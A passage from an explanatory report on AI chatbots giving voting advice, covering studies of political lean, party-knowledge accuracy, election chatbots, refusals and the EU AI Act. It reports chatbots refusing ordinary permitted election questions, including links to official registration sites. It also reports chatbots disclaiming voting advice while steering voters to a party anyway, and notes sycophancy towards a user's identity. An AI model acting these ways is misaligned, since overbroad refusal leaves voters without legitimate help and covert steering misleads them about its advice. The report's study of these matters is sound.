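| Approves 80% | 71% | 47% |
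| Approves 10% | 22% | 54% |

A model that readily agrees with proposals looks left-wing, and one that is reluctant to agree looks right-wing. Grok and Mistral resembled the reluctant kind in Switzerland. It is unknown whether the older models in the parliamentary study resembled the agreeable kind, but small models in earlier questionnaire tests often agreed with both a demand and its opposite. A tendency to agree can't explain why naming a right-wing party lowered a model's support for an unchanged motion, so at least part of the lean in the parliamentary study is probably real.

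The surest way to reconcile the studies would be to swap their test materials, giving the Swiss referendums to the older models and the parliamentary motions to the newer ones. The results would also include the scores of a voter who always votes yes and one who always votes no, for comparison.

Swedish researchers instead studied what models write. Before the 2026 parliamentary election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on each of 107 political issues. Chalmers's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports just over 148,000 texts, which works out at three for every combination of model, task and issue. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared it with the parties' positions, which came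 from the election's voting advice tools, according to Dagens PS's *Forskare*.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and showed no clear preference for any party in parliament. A model can end up there by writing balanced texts, as GPT mostly did, or by supporting left-wing demands on some issues and right-wing demands on others. Neither pattern means that a model supports the Centre Party, although the headline in Dagens PS describes the chatbots as its supporters.

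Grok was the exception, with clearly different texts on migration, crime and gender. If the models' advice follows their stated positions, Grok should recommend different parties from the other five when all six advise the same Swedish voters, and the difference should be largest among voters who care most about those three subjects. The Chalmers researchers tested the models without any user history. Bastiaan Bruinsma, a member of the team, told Dagens PS that they next want to study what happens when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations with the user.

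## Do chatbots know where the parties stand, and do web search and special election chatbots help?

A chatbot with no political preference can still favour some parties if it is wrong about where they stand. Its mistakes don't create a partisan skew if it is equally inaccurate about every party, because the misdirected voters are spread across all of them. But if it is less accurate about one party than about others with similar positions, that party loses voters to the others and gains few in return.

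Suppose two invented parties, A and B, give the same answer on 85% of a questionnaire's statements and opposite answers on the rest, and are never neutral. A voter who shares all of A's positions asks for advice. The chatbot is right about A on a share *a* of the statements and right about B on a share *b*, and otherwise believes the opposite of the truth. If its errors are random, the voter's average match scores are

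match with A = *a*

match with B = 0.85*b* + 0.15(1 − *b*).

The last term covers statements on which B disagrees with the voter but the chatbot wrongly classifies B as agreeing. The same calculation works for a voter who shares all of B's positions.

| Chatbot's accuracy on A and on B | A's voter: match with A | A's voter: match with B | B's voter: match with A | B's voter: match with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
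| 100% and 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| 82% and 82% | 82% | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| 75% and 95% | 75% | 82% | 68% | 95% |

The chatbot in the second row makes many mistakes and will give some voters of both parties the wrong advice, but neither party gains from it. The chatbot in the third row is right more often on average (85% of the time), yet it would usually recommend B to both voters. A party-knowledge test therefore has to report accuracy for each party, because the average alone can't reveal a skew.

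### Models know centre-right parties worst

In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, how parties from Germany, France and Greece had answered the 22 statements of the EU and I questionnaire for the 2019 European elections. In one test, they gave the model only the party's country and name. In another, they left out the name and gave it only the passage from a party's programme or public statements that the makers of EU and I cite to support their coding of the party's answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

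| Parties' group in the European Parliament | Party's name only | Party's own words only |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| Greens/EFA | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| S&D | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| EPP | 47.6 | 59.1 |
| ID | 67.7 | 56.0 |

Chalkidis and Brandl checked only whether the model correctly identified a party as agreeing or disagreeing, so random guessing would score about 50%. When given only the names, the model was practically no better than chance at identifying how EPP parties such as Germany's CDU had answered.

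Llama did 20 points better on the radical-right ID parties than on the EPP. A habit of answering "agrees" can't explain this result. It would make a model look well informed about left-wing parties, but the model should then do at least as badly on the radical right as on the EPP.

Part of the difficulty is that some parties' positions are unclear. When Chalkidis and Brandl coded the German parties' positions themselves, they reproduced 75% of the CDU's official answers and 90% of the Greens'. They describe the EPP as a "big tent" whose members hold a broad range of views. Such a party may qualify its demands so much that even a careful reader can't tell where it stands.

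Oddly, the model did worse on the ID parties with their own words than with their names. It may have applied a general picture of radical-right positions whenever it recognised a name.

In a third test, the model was given a passage and had to pick the party it came from. For German passages, it usually chose the right party or a politically close one. It too often assigned French and Greek passages to parties from The Left and S&D. This task is closer to voting advice than the other two, since a chatbot advising a voter also has to match a set of views to a party.

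Tests of other models found the same weakness. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) found that Mixtral, an open model by Mistral, was 50% to 95% accurate, depending on a party's European group. Accuracy was higher for groups with a distinct profile, such as the Greens and ID, and lower for the EPP, the liberal Renew and the Eurosceptic ECR. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six commercial models had limited ability to state German parties' positions correctly, particularly those of centrist parties.

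If current chatbots are still least accurate about the positions of centre-right parties and fairly accurate about those of the radical right, they will direct some conservative voters to a radical-right party even without any political preference. Gemini moved voters in that direction in Germany, and the Dutch chatbots hardly ever named the Christian Democratic CDA. But nobody has measured accuracy and advice together in the same model, and the explanation does not fit the results on the left. Llama 2 was slightly more accurate about parties from The Left than about social democratic ones, yet Gemini moved Die Linke's voters to the SPD.

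The CDU's low score also shows that models don't necessarily give a well-known party's positions accurately. Few German parties get more press coverage, but a model can be trained on a great deal of text about a party's leaders and coalition talks without learning its positions on 22 specific demands.

### What happens when a model plays a politician

The GermanPartiesQA benchmark contains 418 statements, 38 from each of the Wahl-O-Mats for ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. In the study's first version, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave the statements to two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. When they answered for themselves, all six models matched the AfD least. The OpenAI and Anthropic models matched the Greens most, and the Cohere models matched the SPD most.

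The researchers then added a description of a parliamentary group's leader to the prompt, giving the politician's party, gender, year of birth and education. One version began "I am" and tested whether the model adapts to the user's identity. Researchers call this adaptation sycophancy when the model tells users what they want to hear even if it is wrong. The other version began "You are" and tested steerability, meaning how far an instruction can push a model into a role. Batzner and colleagues expected the model to adapt only partly to a user and completely to a role.

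They found hardly any difference. The table shows ChatGPT 3.5's match scores with each politician's own party.

| Politician in the prompt | No politician | "I am" | "You are" | Best-matching party for "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietmar Bartsch (The Left) | 59% | 69% | 65% | Greens (67%) |
| Katharina Dröge (Greens) | 64% | 73% | 70% | Greens |
| Rolf Mützenich (SPD) | 62% | 66% | 67% | Greens (68%) |
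| Christian Dürr (FDP) | 53% | 62% | 61% | FDP |
| Friedrich Merz (CDU/CSU) | 55% | 63% | 68% | CDU/CSU |
| Alice Weidel (AfD) | 43% | 55% | 56% | CDU/CSU (64%) |

A perfect imitation would score 100%. In each role, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the correct party, but only by 5 to 13 points, and in half of the roles they matched another party better. As Weidel, ChatGPT matched the AfD little better than random answers would, and its answers were closer to the positions of the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

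These scores depend on a model's willingness to speak for a party as well as its knowledge of the party's positions. A model that can correctly state that the AfD rejects a demand might still hold back from rejecting it, even when answering as Weidel. Batzner and colleagues also counted refusals and balanced replies as neutral answers, which pull a score towards 50%. This may explain why the AfD was the hardest role here, while the 2025 version reports that the models' knowledge is weakest for centrist parties. Asking directly what a party's position is avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to speak for the party.

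Batzner and colleagues argue against calling the shift sycophancy, because both kinds of prompt shifted ChatGPT's answers about equally, including the kind in which no user held the views in question. The 2025 version describes the effect as steerability through a persona. It adds that each model had its own political pattern and degree of steerability, and that both stayed the same when the researchers changed the randomness setting. A result for one company's model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another's.

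The "I am" prompt may not have separated adjusting answers to please the user from answering as the politician. If someone writes "I am Friedrich Merz" and asks for answers to a questionnaire, a model could reasonably interpret this as a request to fill in Merz's answers. A clearer test would have users mention their party and then ask a factual question, such as whether the Greens support a speed limit. If the answer becomes less accurate when the user belongs to a rival party, the model is adjusting its answer to suit the user.

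### Knowing the order but not the distances

A proximity model depends on how far each party is from the voter. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested whether language models can estimate such distances or can only identify which party goes further than another. They asked seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, about four large parties in Japan and four in South Korea.

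The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders divide each election manifesto into short units, assign every unit to a policy category and publish each category's percentage of the manifesto. These percentages measure how much a party writes about an issue, not its position on it. Attia and Chudziak turned them into four levels, from "not a stated priority" (under 1% of the manifesto) to "core priority" (10% or more).

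In the absolute condition, the models gave the level for one named party. In the relative condition, they named which of a country's four parties put the most emphasis on the issue and which put the least. The models had no web access and saw each question in a separate conversation. The last column of the table shows how well someone could do without any knowledge, by guessing or by always giving the same answer, whichever works better.

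| Task | Models correct | Without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 25.0% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 35.3% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Come within one level of it | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered the parties clearly better than guessing would, but their priority levels would have been more accurate if they had answered "not a stated priority" every time. Most of their errors overstated how much priority a party gave an issue. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, but it was one in only 34%. If a model overrates every party by a similar amount, their order stays the same. Ranking the parties by the levels the models gave, which were mostly wrong, identified the right top party in 53% of cases. Asking for the top party directly did so in 60% of the same cases, but with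 only 36 cases, that difference means little.

Claude Sonnet answered "I don't know" to 54% of the absolute questions, while most of the other chatbots rarely did. That answer is better for a voter than a confident guess.

Attia and Chudziak then repeated the test with the correct levels of all four parties in the prompt, and accuracy rose from 22% to 96%. This shows that the models understood the scale, so their earlier failure was most likely due to missing knowledge. Because the prompt contained the answers, the result doesn't show whether the models could have worked out the levels from the manifestos.

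Measured consistency also depended on how researchers read the answers. The models ended each reply with a labelled line naming their choice. Judged by these lines, a model's comparison and its separate placements agreed on the top party in 86% of cases. When Attia and Chudziak instead searched ordinary prose for the party name nearest to a word such as "most", agreement fell to 58%. In a quarter of the replies, this method identified the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis. Such search methods may cause some of the inconsistency that researchers find in chatbots' political answers.

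#### A hypothesis about well-known parties

Suppose a chatbot knows the order of the parties on immigration but not the distances between them. It knows that Party B wants stricter rules than Party A, and that both want stricter rules than Party C. A voter who wants somewhat less immigration could belong with A or B, and the order alone doesn't settle which. The chatbot's choice would then depend on something else, most plausibly how often each party's name appeared in its training texts, so it might recommend the best-known party on the voter's side.

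This would fit the Dutch advice, which concentrated on two parties. It fits the Danish tests by University of Copenhagen researchers less well, because some models never put Venstre first, even though it is one of the country's best-known parties.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need the model's own placement of every party, a count of how often each party appears in news or web texts, and the model's advice to a fixed set of voters, all for the same model and election. If the hypothesis is right, the excess recommendations should go to the most frequently mentioned party on each side, mainly in advice to voters who stand between two parties. They should also shrink once the prompt states every party's position. If they don't, the cause lies in how the model weighs positions, and better knowledge won't help.

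A model could also get the distances systematically wrong. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2025 comparison by Caliskan and colleagues, in which models placed extreme parties closer to the centre than human coders did. In the earlier immigration example, the voter is at 9, Party A at 8 and Party B at 11. A chatbot that halved each party's distance from the midpoint of 6 would put A at 7 and B at 8.5, and would recommend B.

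A chatbot that uses the ordinary proximity rule but thinks every party is more moderate than it is would give the same advice as one that uses discounting, so we can't distinguish the two from the advice alone. When ChatGPT played Weidel, it gave her milder positions than her party's, which fits the idea that chatbots see parties as too moderate. But neither explanation accounts for Gemini preferring the SPD to Die Linke.

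### Does web search help?

If missing knowledge is the problem, giving the model the right documents should help. Chalkidis tested this on two open models from December 2023, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. The models had to predict how 27 parties had answered the 30 statements of EU and I for the 2024 European elections. The parties were the five most popular in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, plus seven Europe-wide parties.

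He compared four set-ups. In the first, the model got only the party's name and the statement. In the second, a search program looked up the statement on the web and added what it found to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the third, which he calls self-reflection, the model first had to summarise the party and guess the party's general view of the subject, and then answered using those two replies. In the fourth, the model got the passage that EU and I's experts had chosen as evidence of the party's position.

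| What the model had to work with | Mistral 7B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Party's name only | 76% | 82% |
| Web search results | about 84% | about 85% |
| Its own preliminary answers | 77% | 84% |
| Passage chosen by experts | 91% | 91% |

Web search removed about a third of the smaller model's errors but only a sixth of Mixtral's. Self-questioning, which adds no new information, made little difference to either model. With the experts' passages, both models reached the same accuracy, and Mixtral's errors fell by half. Most of the errors that web search failed to fix therefore came from not finding the right passage. Even with the experts' passages, the models still got one answer in eleven wrong.

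The improvement also came largely from parties for which Mixtral's accuracy had been low. The experts' passages raised its accuracy by 15 points for parties from ECR and by 5 for those from the EPP. This difference matters more for skew than the average improvement does, because it narrows the accuracy gap between parties.

The search program used the statement itself as its query and most often returned Wikipedia (14% of sources), Politico (6%) and *The Guardian* (5%). The two English-language news outlets are unlikely to report a Spanish or Italian party's position on a specific demand. For the seven Europe-wide parties, Chalkidis also tried using paragraphs from their manifestos instead of web results. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, or about three of 210 answers, because the program often picked paragraphs that had little to do with the statement.

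These results come from one search program and two models that are now nearly three years old. Newer chatbots may find better passages, but web search can add its own skew if some parties' material is easier to reach. In the Japanese test of February 2026, the models could search the web and still directed most opponents of constitutional change to the Communist Party, which publishes a newspaper on an open website.

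### Chatbots built for elections

Some developers have built election chatbots that look up party documents before they answer. Two were well known in Germany before the federal election of February 2025. Wahl.Chat runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and searches party manifestos, and it uses the search engine Perplexity for current information. WAHLWEISE started in 2024 for three state elections and combines a similar search with Meta's Llama. Their developers promise neutral information.

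*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, by a team from TU Dortmund University and its partners, tested both tools with the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. The team first had three general models give their own answers to the statements, to see whether such models lean politically. The table gives their average match scores over five runs, with extra weight on the statements the models called important.

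| Party | ChatGPT 4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (70B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 81% | 78% | 70% |
| Greens | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| SPD | 75% | 86% | 68% |
| BSW | 65% | 67% | 57% |
| FDP | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| CDU/CSU | 48% | 45% | 49% |
| AfD | 27% | 25% | 32% |

The paper's text swaps DeepSeek V3's figures for the FDP and the CDU/CSU, which are less than two points apart. ChatGPT sometimes answered only after the researchers told it to behave like a human, and DeepSeek V3 only after they told it to assume the role of a voter.

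For the election tools, the researchers instead asked what position a party takes and compared the reply with the party's own answer to the Wahl-O-Mat. They asked about the SPD, the Greens, the FDP, the CDU and the AfD. They used two wordings, one that offered "neutral" as a possible position and one that asked only whether the party agrees or not, which gave 380 answers per tool.

Wahl.Chat deviated from the parties' own answers in 25% of cases. Most of these deviations involved a neutral answer on one side, but in 21 cases (5.5%) the tool reported the opposite of the party's position, most often for the FDP and the CDU. Together, the deviations would reduce a perfect match between a voter and a party from 100% to about 85% under the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule. An error of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two parties that differ on only a few statements.

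Wahl.Chat deviated most often for the Greens (32%) and least often for the AfD (21%). If a model's political lean made it more accurate about the parties it agrees with, Wahl.Chat should have deviated least for the Greens. The difference is eight answers out of 76 per party and could be chance, but it does not support the idea that a left-leaning model misrepresents mainly right-wing parties.

A tool can misreport a party's position even when it has found a relevant passage. The FDP and the CDU both wanted to keep allowing new heating systems that run entirely on gas or oil, but Wahl.Chat reported that both were against it. For the FDP, it had found passages about climate-friendly heating and carbon trading and inferred that the party might oppose fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat was also asked in two different wordings whether the AfD wants automated facial recognition at railway stations, and it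 answered no to one and yes to the other.

WAHLWEISE deviated from the parties' stated positions in 54% of cases, only somewhat better than the roughly 67% expected from picking one of three answers at random. When the wording offered "neutral" as an answer, its answers for one party were right in only 26% of cases, worse than guessing. It even failed to identify that the SPD, the chancellor's party, wanted to continue military aid to Ukraine. Manipulated prompts could also lead it to make false claims about parties.

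WAHLWEISE's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, its answer changed from "agrees" or "neutral" to "disagrees" when the question no longer mentioned neutrality. None changed in the other direction. The tool seems to have answered "disagrees" when it lacked evidence. This alone could produce a skew, because an automatic "disagrees" is right more often for parties that reject many demands than for parties that support them.

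Some deviations may not be errors, because the Dortmund team counted a reply that the manifesto contains no clear position as neutral, and sometimes that reply may have been correct. The tools also changed quickly, and in spot checks a few days later the researchers couldn't reproduce all their results, particularly for Wahl.Chat. They didn't ask ChatGPT or DeepSeek what the parties' positions were, so the test doesn't show whether looking up manifestos made the tools better or worse than the models alone.

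#### How users respond

Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave an election chatbot to 331 people in Germany in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with written instructions and had no party documents to search. Users could first ask it anything they liked. It then asked for their views on up to ten policy statements, explained how their answers compared with the positions of the parties they had selected, and finally ranked those parties.

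The median conversation lasted ten minutes, and 39% of users answered all ten statements. Users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they now understood the political landscape better. Those without a university degree had about twice the odds of giving a higher rating as those with a master's degree. If this reflects real learning, such a chatbot could help people who seldom use VAAs. But the study had no control group and didn't test anyone's knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the chatbot's answers were wrong, and wrong answers can still make people feel well informed.

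The further right users placed themselves, the more likely they were to consider the chatbot biased. The odds rose by about a third with each step to the right on a scale from 0 to 10, so a user at 8 had roughly four times the odds of a user at 3. These users may have noticed a real lean or expected one from the start. The sample isn't representative of German voters. Its average position was 3.8, left of the middle, and only 7% favoured the CDU/CSU, which won 30% of the vote. Most users (88%) had also used the Wahl-O-Mat before.

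Zhu and colleagues also interviewed ten of the users, and nine wanted the chatbot to show its sources. Links to sources alone don't prevent errors, though. Wahl.Chat's guidelines require them in every response, but the tool still got the FDP's position on heating wrong.

A more cautious design lets the chatbot answer questions about the statements but not rank the parties. *In pursuit of informed voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports three experiments with VAAs that include such a chatbot, the first with 93 university students during the 2023 Dutch election campaign. According to Garzia and colleagues, users of these tools were less confused than users of an ordinary VAA and felt that they knew more, whatever their level of political sophistication. If a published formula still calculates the match, a mistake in the chatbot's explanation can mislead a user about one statement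 but can't change how the tool places the parties.

The Danish project *AI ValgChat FV26* built a chatbot for the 2026 parliamentary election using OpenEuroLLM-Danish, an open model for Danish. The model still makes the recommendation, but the project tries to control the information that goes into it. The program first determines what kind of question a user is asking. For simple facts, such as a party's leader or founding year, it can use a prepared list. For policy questions, it searches a separate collection of texts for each party, so it has material even on parties with little press coverage. When a user wants advice, the program asks follow-up questions and records the priorities the user mentions.

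The separate collections address the problem that web search gives some parties better sources than others. But they contain only the parties' programmes of principles, text from their websites where no such programme exists, and Danish Wikipedia pages. A programme of principles may not cover a specific demand in the current campaign, and the model's answer would then be a guess, as Wahl.Chat's was on heating. The ranking also has no fixed scoring formula, so the weighting of a voter's views still depends on the language model.

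The project's description gives no accuracy figures. Its makers want to learn what people ask and where the chatbot becomes overconfident or inconsistent. They could test its knowledge by asking it for every party's position on the statements in a Danish candidate test. They could then use an ordinary proximity formula to rank the parties from those same positions. Any difference between that ranking and the chatbot's recommendation would come from how the model weighs the voter's views.

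## Should chatbots refuse to give voting advice, and what rules apply?

A developer can avoid skewed voting advice by making its chatbot refuse to give any. The Dutch Data Protection Authority wants all providers to do this. But chatbots often say they can't recommend a party and then steer the voter towards one anyway. Others have refused so broadly that voters couldn't get a link to an official election website.

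### What the companies promise

In a statement updated three days after the US election of November 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had tried to stop its chatbot from stating political preferences or recommending candidates, "even when asked explicitly". It gave no figures on how often this worked.

OpenAI's current policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated on 20 October, does not include the promise. OpenAI now describes ChatGPT as objective by default, "with the user in control", and says it designs the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts. It also bans political advertising in ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages. ChatGPT could follow these rules and still tell a voter which party fits their views best.

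Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) doesn't include a promise to withhold recommendations either. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and wants its answers to help people reach their own conclusions. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. On another test of 600 election-related requests, half harmful and half legitimate, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Neither test measures whether Claude matches voters with the right party, and a chatbot could describe the PVV and the CDA with equal care but still recommend the PVV to a CDA voter.

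*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, by tech policy analyst Bernard (2026), also covers the other companies. Google's Gemini, which refused most election questions in 2024, now answers them, though Google's standard search results still omit AI answers about elections. Google's election statement doesn't discuss political bias. Mistral has election rules and some safeguards. xAI has no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a report in the *San Francisco Standard* that its chatbot readily endorses candidates.

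OpenAI and Anthropic both mark models down in their bias tests for refusing to discuss certain political topics. Bernard doubts that such refusals indicate bias. A chatbot that refuses everyone favours no party, but these tests give the companies a reason to make their models refuse less.

### What the chatbots do

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to fill in her ballot. Claude declined at first but later linked to voter guides. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) writes that Claude and ChatGPT often reply that they can't give voting advice but suggest a party or candidate anyway.

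The Hungarian test shows in detail what such partial refusals look like. The preliminary report on the test, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), covers the profiles for Fidesz, then in government, and its challenger Tisza. The table shows how many of ten answers had each feature when the user asked whom to vote for.

| | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile |
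|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the right party first | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Mentioned parties that weren't running | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Gemini explicitly recommended Fidesz to the Fidesz voter. In the other three cases, the chatbots gave a long analysis that favoured some parties without explicitly recommending one, sometimes after a formal refusal. For the Tisza voter, half of ChatGPT's answers named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of reaching the 5% threshold, as the closest match. A company that counted only explicit recommendations would conclude that ChatGPT had kept its 2024 promise in this test, although its analyses pointed Tisza voters to other parties.

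A company's policy also doesn't reliably predict how its chatbot behaves. xAI has no clear election policy, but its chatbot Grok gave the most even-handed answers of the five chatbots that replied to political questions in Democracy Reporting International's German test of January 2025.

### The case for refusing

Weinmann and Allen, who ran that test for Democracy Reporting International, want chatbots to refuse all questions about politics and the electoral process, in every language, unless companies fully implement the European Commission's election guidelines. They argue that voters will look elsewhere if a chatbot refuses to answer, but may miss a deadline or not vote if it gives them a wrong answer.

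Weinmann and Allen's evidence comes mainly from 15 practical questions, which they asked in German and English. Gemini and Copilot refused to answer any of them. Perplexity gave 10 false or misleading answers out of 30, ChatGPT 4.0 gave 6, and ChatGPT 4.0 Turbo and Grok gave 2 each. They report error rates of 16% in German and 7% in English, which match these counts only if the refusals are included in the total. For the four chatbots that answered, the rates were about 23% and 10%.

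Whether refusing is better depends on how many voters then find the answer themselves. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a voter, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −2 because it might cost them their vote. If a share *e* of a chatbot's answers is wrong, answering is worth, on average,

(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 1 − 3*e*.

Refusing is worth *q*, the share of voters who find the correct answer elsewhere. Perplexity was wrong a third of the time, so its answers were worth 0 on average, and refusing would have been better if any voters found the correct answer elsewhere. Grok was wrong one time in 15, so its answers were worth 0.8, and refusing would be better only if more than 80% of voters did so. The value of −2 for a wrong answer is arbitrary, and the calculation treats partly correct answers as correct, but it shows that a chatbot's error rate can determine whether it should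 refuse.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objects to chatbots giving voting advice because the advice lacks transparency and the training data and web pages behind it may be wrong or out of date. Voters may therefore end up with a party that doesn't suit them without noticing, and the authority believes the integrity of elections is at stake.

This argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a badly informed friend, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with every user, while different friends make different mistakes that partly cancel out. Suppose 10 million people vote, 5% of them ask a chatbot, and it recommends one party 23 percentage points too often, as the Dutch chatbots did with the PVV. That party receives 115,000 extra recommendations. If a tenth of these voters follow the advice and would otherwise have chosen another party, the party gains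 11,500 votes, or about a sixth of a seat in a 150-seat parliament. If half do, it gains nearly a whole seat. The Dutch figure comes from invented voters spread evenly across the parties, so the excess among real voters could be quite different.

Errors may be more common in local elections, where models have less information. Erikson cites a follow-up by the Dutch authority, which found that before the March 2026 municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

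### The case against refusing

Refusing might do the most harm to people who know little about politics. In the German test of Gemini, following its advice increased congruence more for voters with little political interest than for others, though the test covered only three issues. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that such people are also the least likely to use voter guides. Erikson adds that a chatbot can answer almost any question at the user's own level, at any time and without judgement. She concludes that governments should improve the advice and keep it available. None of this shows that the advice is good enough yet, and voters who know little about the parties are also the least able to notice a wrong recommendation.

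Refusals can also be inconsistent across countries, models and languages. In 2024 Gemini answered most of the questions about Cyprus and none of those about Spain, and in the Swiss study it refused nearly every referendum question while the other models answered. When Democracy Reporting International repeated its European election test in June 2024, Copilot refused to answer in English, which most European voters wouldn't normally use, but still gave wrong or partly wrong answers in other languages.

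A chatbot that refuses to advise some voters but not others can favour a party, even if each refusal looks cautious and all the information it gives is accurate. In Hungary, Gemini gave Fidesz voters a clear recommendation but gave Tisza voters only an analysis.

A broad refusal also blocks harmless questions, though a chatbot can decline to choose a party and still explain how to vote by post. Gemini and Copilot refused all 15 of Weinmann and Allen's questions, including one that asked only for links to official information about voter registration. Weinmann and Allen call the refusals responsible, but they also want chatbots to send voters to official sources, which Gemini and Copilot did not do.

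Finally, refusing works less well if only some companies do it. A voter can ask another chatbot for a recommendation, and that chatbot may be no more accurate than the one that refused.

### Referrals and lists of parties

Many chatbots already refer users elsewhere for practical questions. In the month before the 2024 US election, about a million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, according to OpenAI. On election day and the day after, around two million responses referred people asking for results to news sources. These figures don't show how many people followed the referrals. ChatGPT now shows registration and polling information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and Claude displays a banner linking to the same organisation's TurboVote site.

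None of these referrals helps a voter choose a party. For that, Liberties wants chatbots to send people to a trusted VAA. In its Hungarian test, the chatbots rarely directed users to a better source. They couldn't have sent anyone to Voksmonitor, a VAA that hadn't yet opened to the public when the test took place in late March. A referral to a VAA is only useful if one is already online for the election, and even then it may not help voters who dislike long questionnaires.

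A chatbot can also describe several parties and leave the choice to the voter. Grok did this fairly well in January 2025, and often added questions to help users think about their own preferences. Such a list can still be skewed. Other chatbots in the same test repeatedly omitted The Left. The list also has to be based on up-to-date information. Nearly all the Hungarian answers mentioned parties that weren't running, which checking the official list of parties would have prevented.

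Web search may help with this. When Anthropic tested its models on more than 600 questions about the US midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The test did not measure whether their answers were correct. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on whether users were better informed after receiving a referral.

### Is a chatbot a high-risk system under the AI Act?

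The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including a risk assessment before they can enter the European market. This category covers AI systems "intended to be used" to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum (European Union, 2024, Annex III, point 8(b)). It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

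A chatbot that ranks parties for a voter produces output that the voter sees. The dispute is over the word "intended", because companies market their chatbots for general use, not as voting aids.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on this question. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the parts on elections. Under the draft, a system must aim to affect people's choice or turnout, and being able to do so by accident isn't enough. An AI system that asks voters for their views, compares them with the parties' positions and presents the closest match is high-risk. (This also describes what the Wahl-O-Mat does, but the Act applies only to AI systems, and the Wahl-O-Mat's matching rule is simple arithmetic.)

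General-purpose systems fall outside the category if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. The draft's two examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts about procedures, parties and candidates. EPD infers that a general chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, and it wants the Commission to say so openly and explain which safeguards are enough.

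Companies may not be able to avoid the high-risk category just by forbidding such use in their terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft to mean that a broadly marketed AI system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes those purposes in all its documentation.

In the Hungarian test, the chatbots opened with disclaimers that resemble the Commission's first example, but then compared the voter's views with the parties' positions, which the draft treats as high-risk. It would make little sense to accept a disclaimer as a sufficient safeguard when the rest of the answer does what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

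Careful advice could also fall into the high-risk category. A chatbot that lists all the parties' positions provides neutral information. If it also explains how each party fits the voter's views, it comes close to the draft's description of a voting advice tool, even if it doesn't recommend a party. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to refuse, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's own bias tests discourage refusals.

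The Dutch authority's call for voting advice systems to meet the high-risk requirements is about what the rules should achieve, so it doesn't settle whether they already cover ChatGPT. The Commission's guidelines won't settle that either. The law firm guide *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and EPD expects the final version by the end of the year.

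The requirements don't apply yet either. Euronews reported in October 2025 that they would start in August 2026. The EU then postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Liberties. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. That is after the French presidential election due in spring 2027 but before the next European Parliament elections in 2029.

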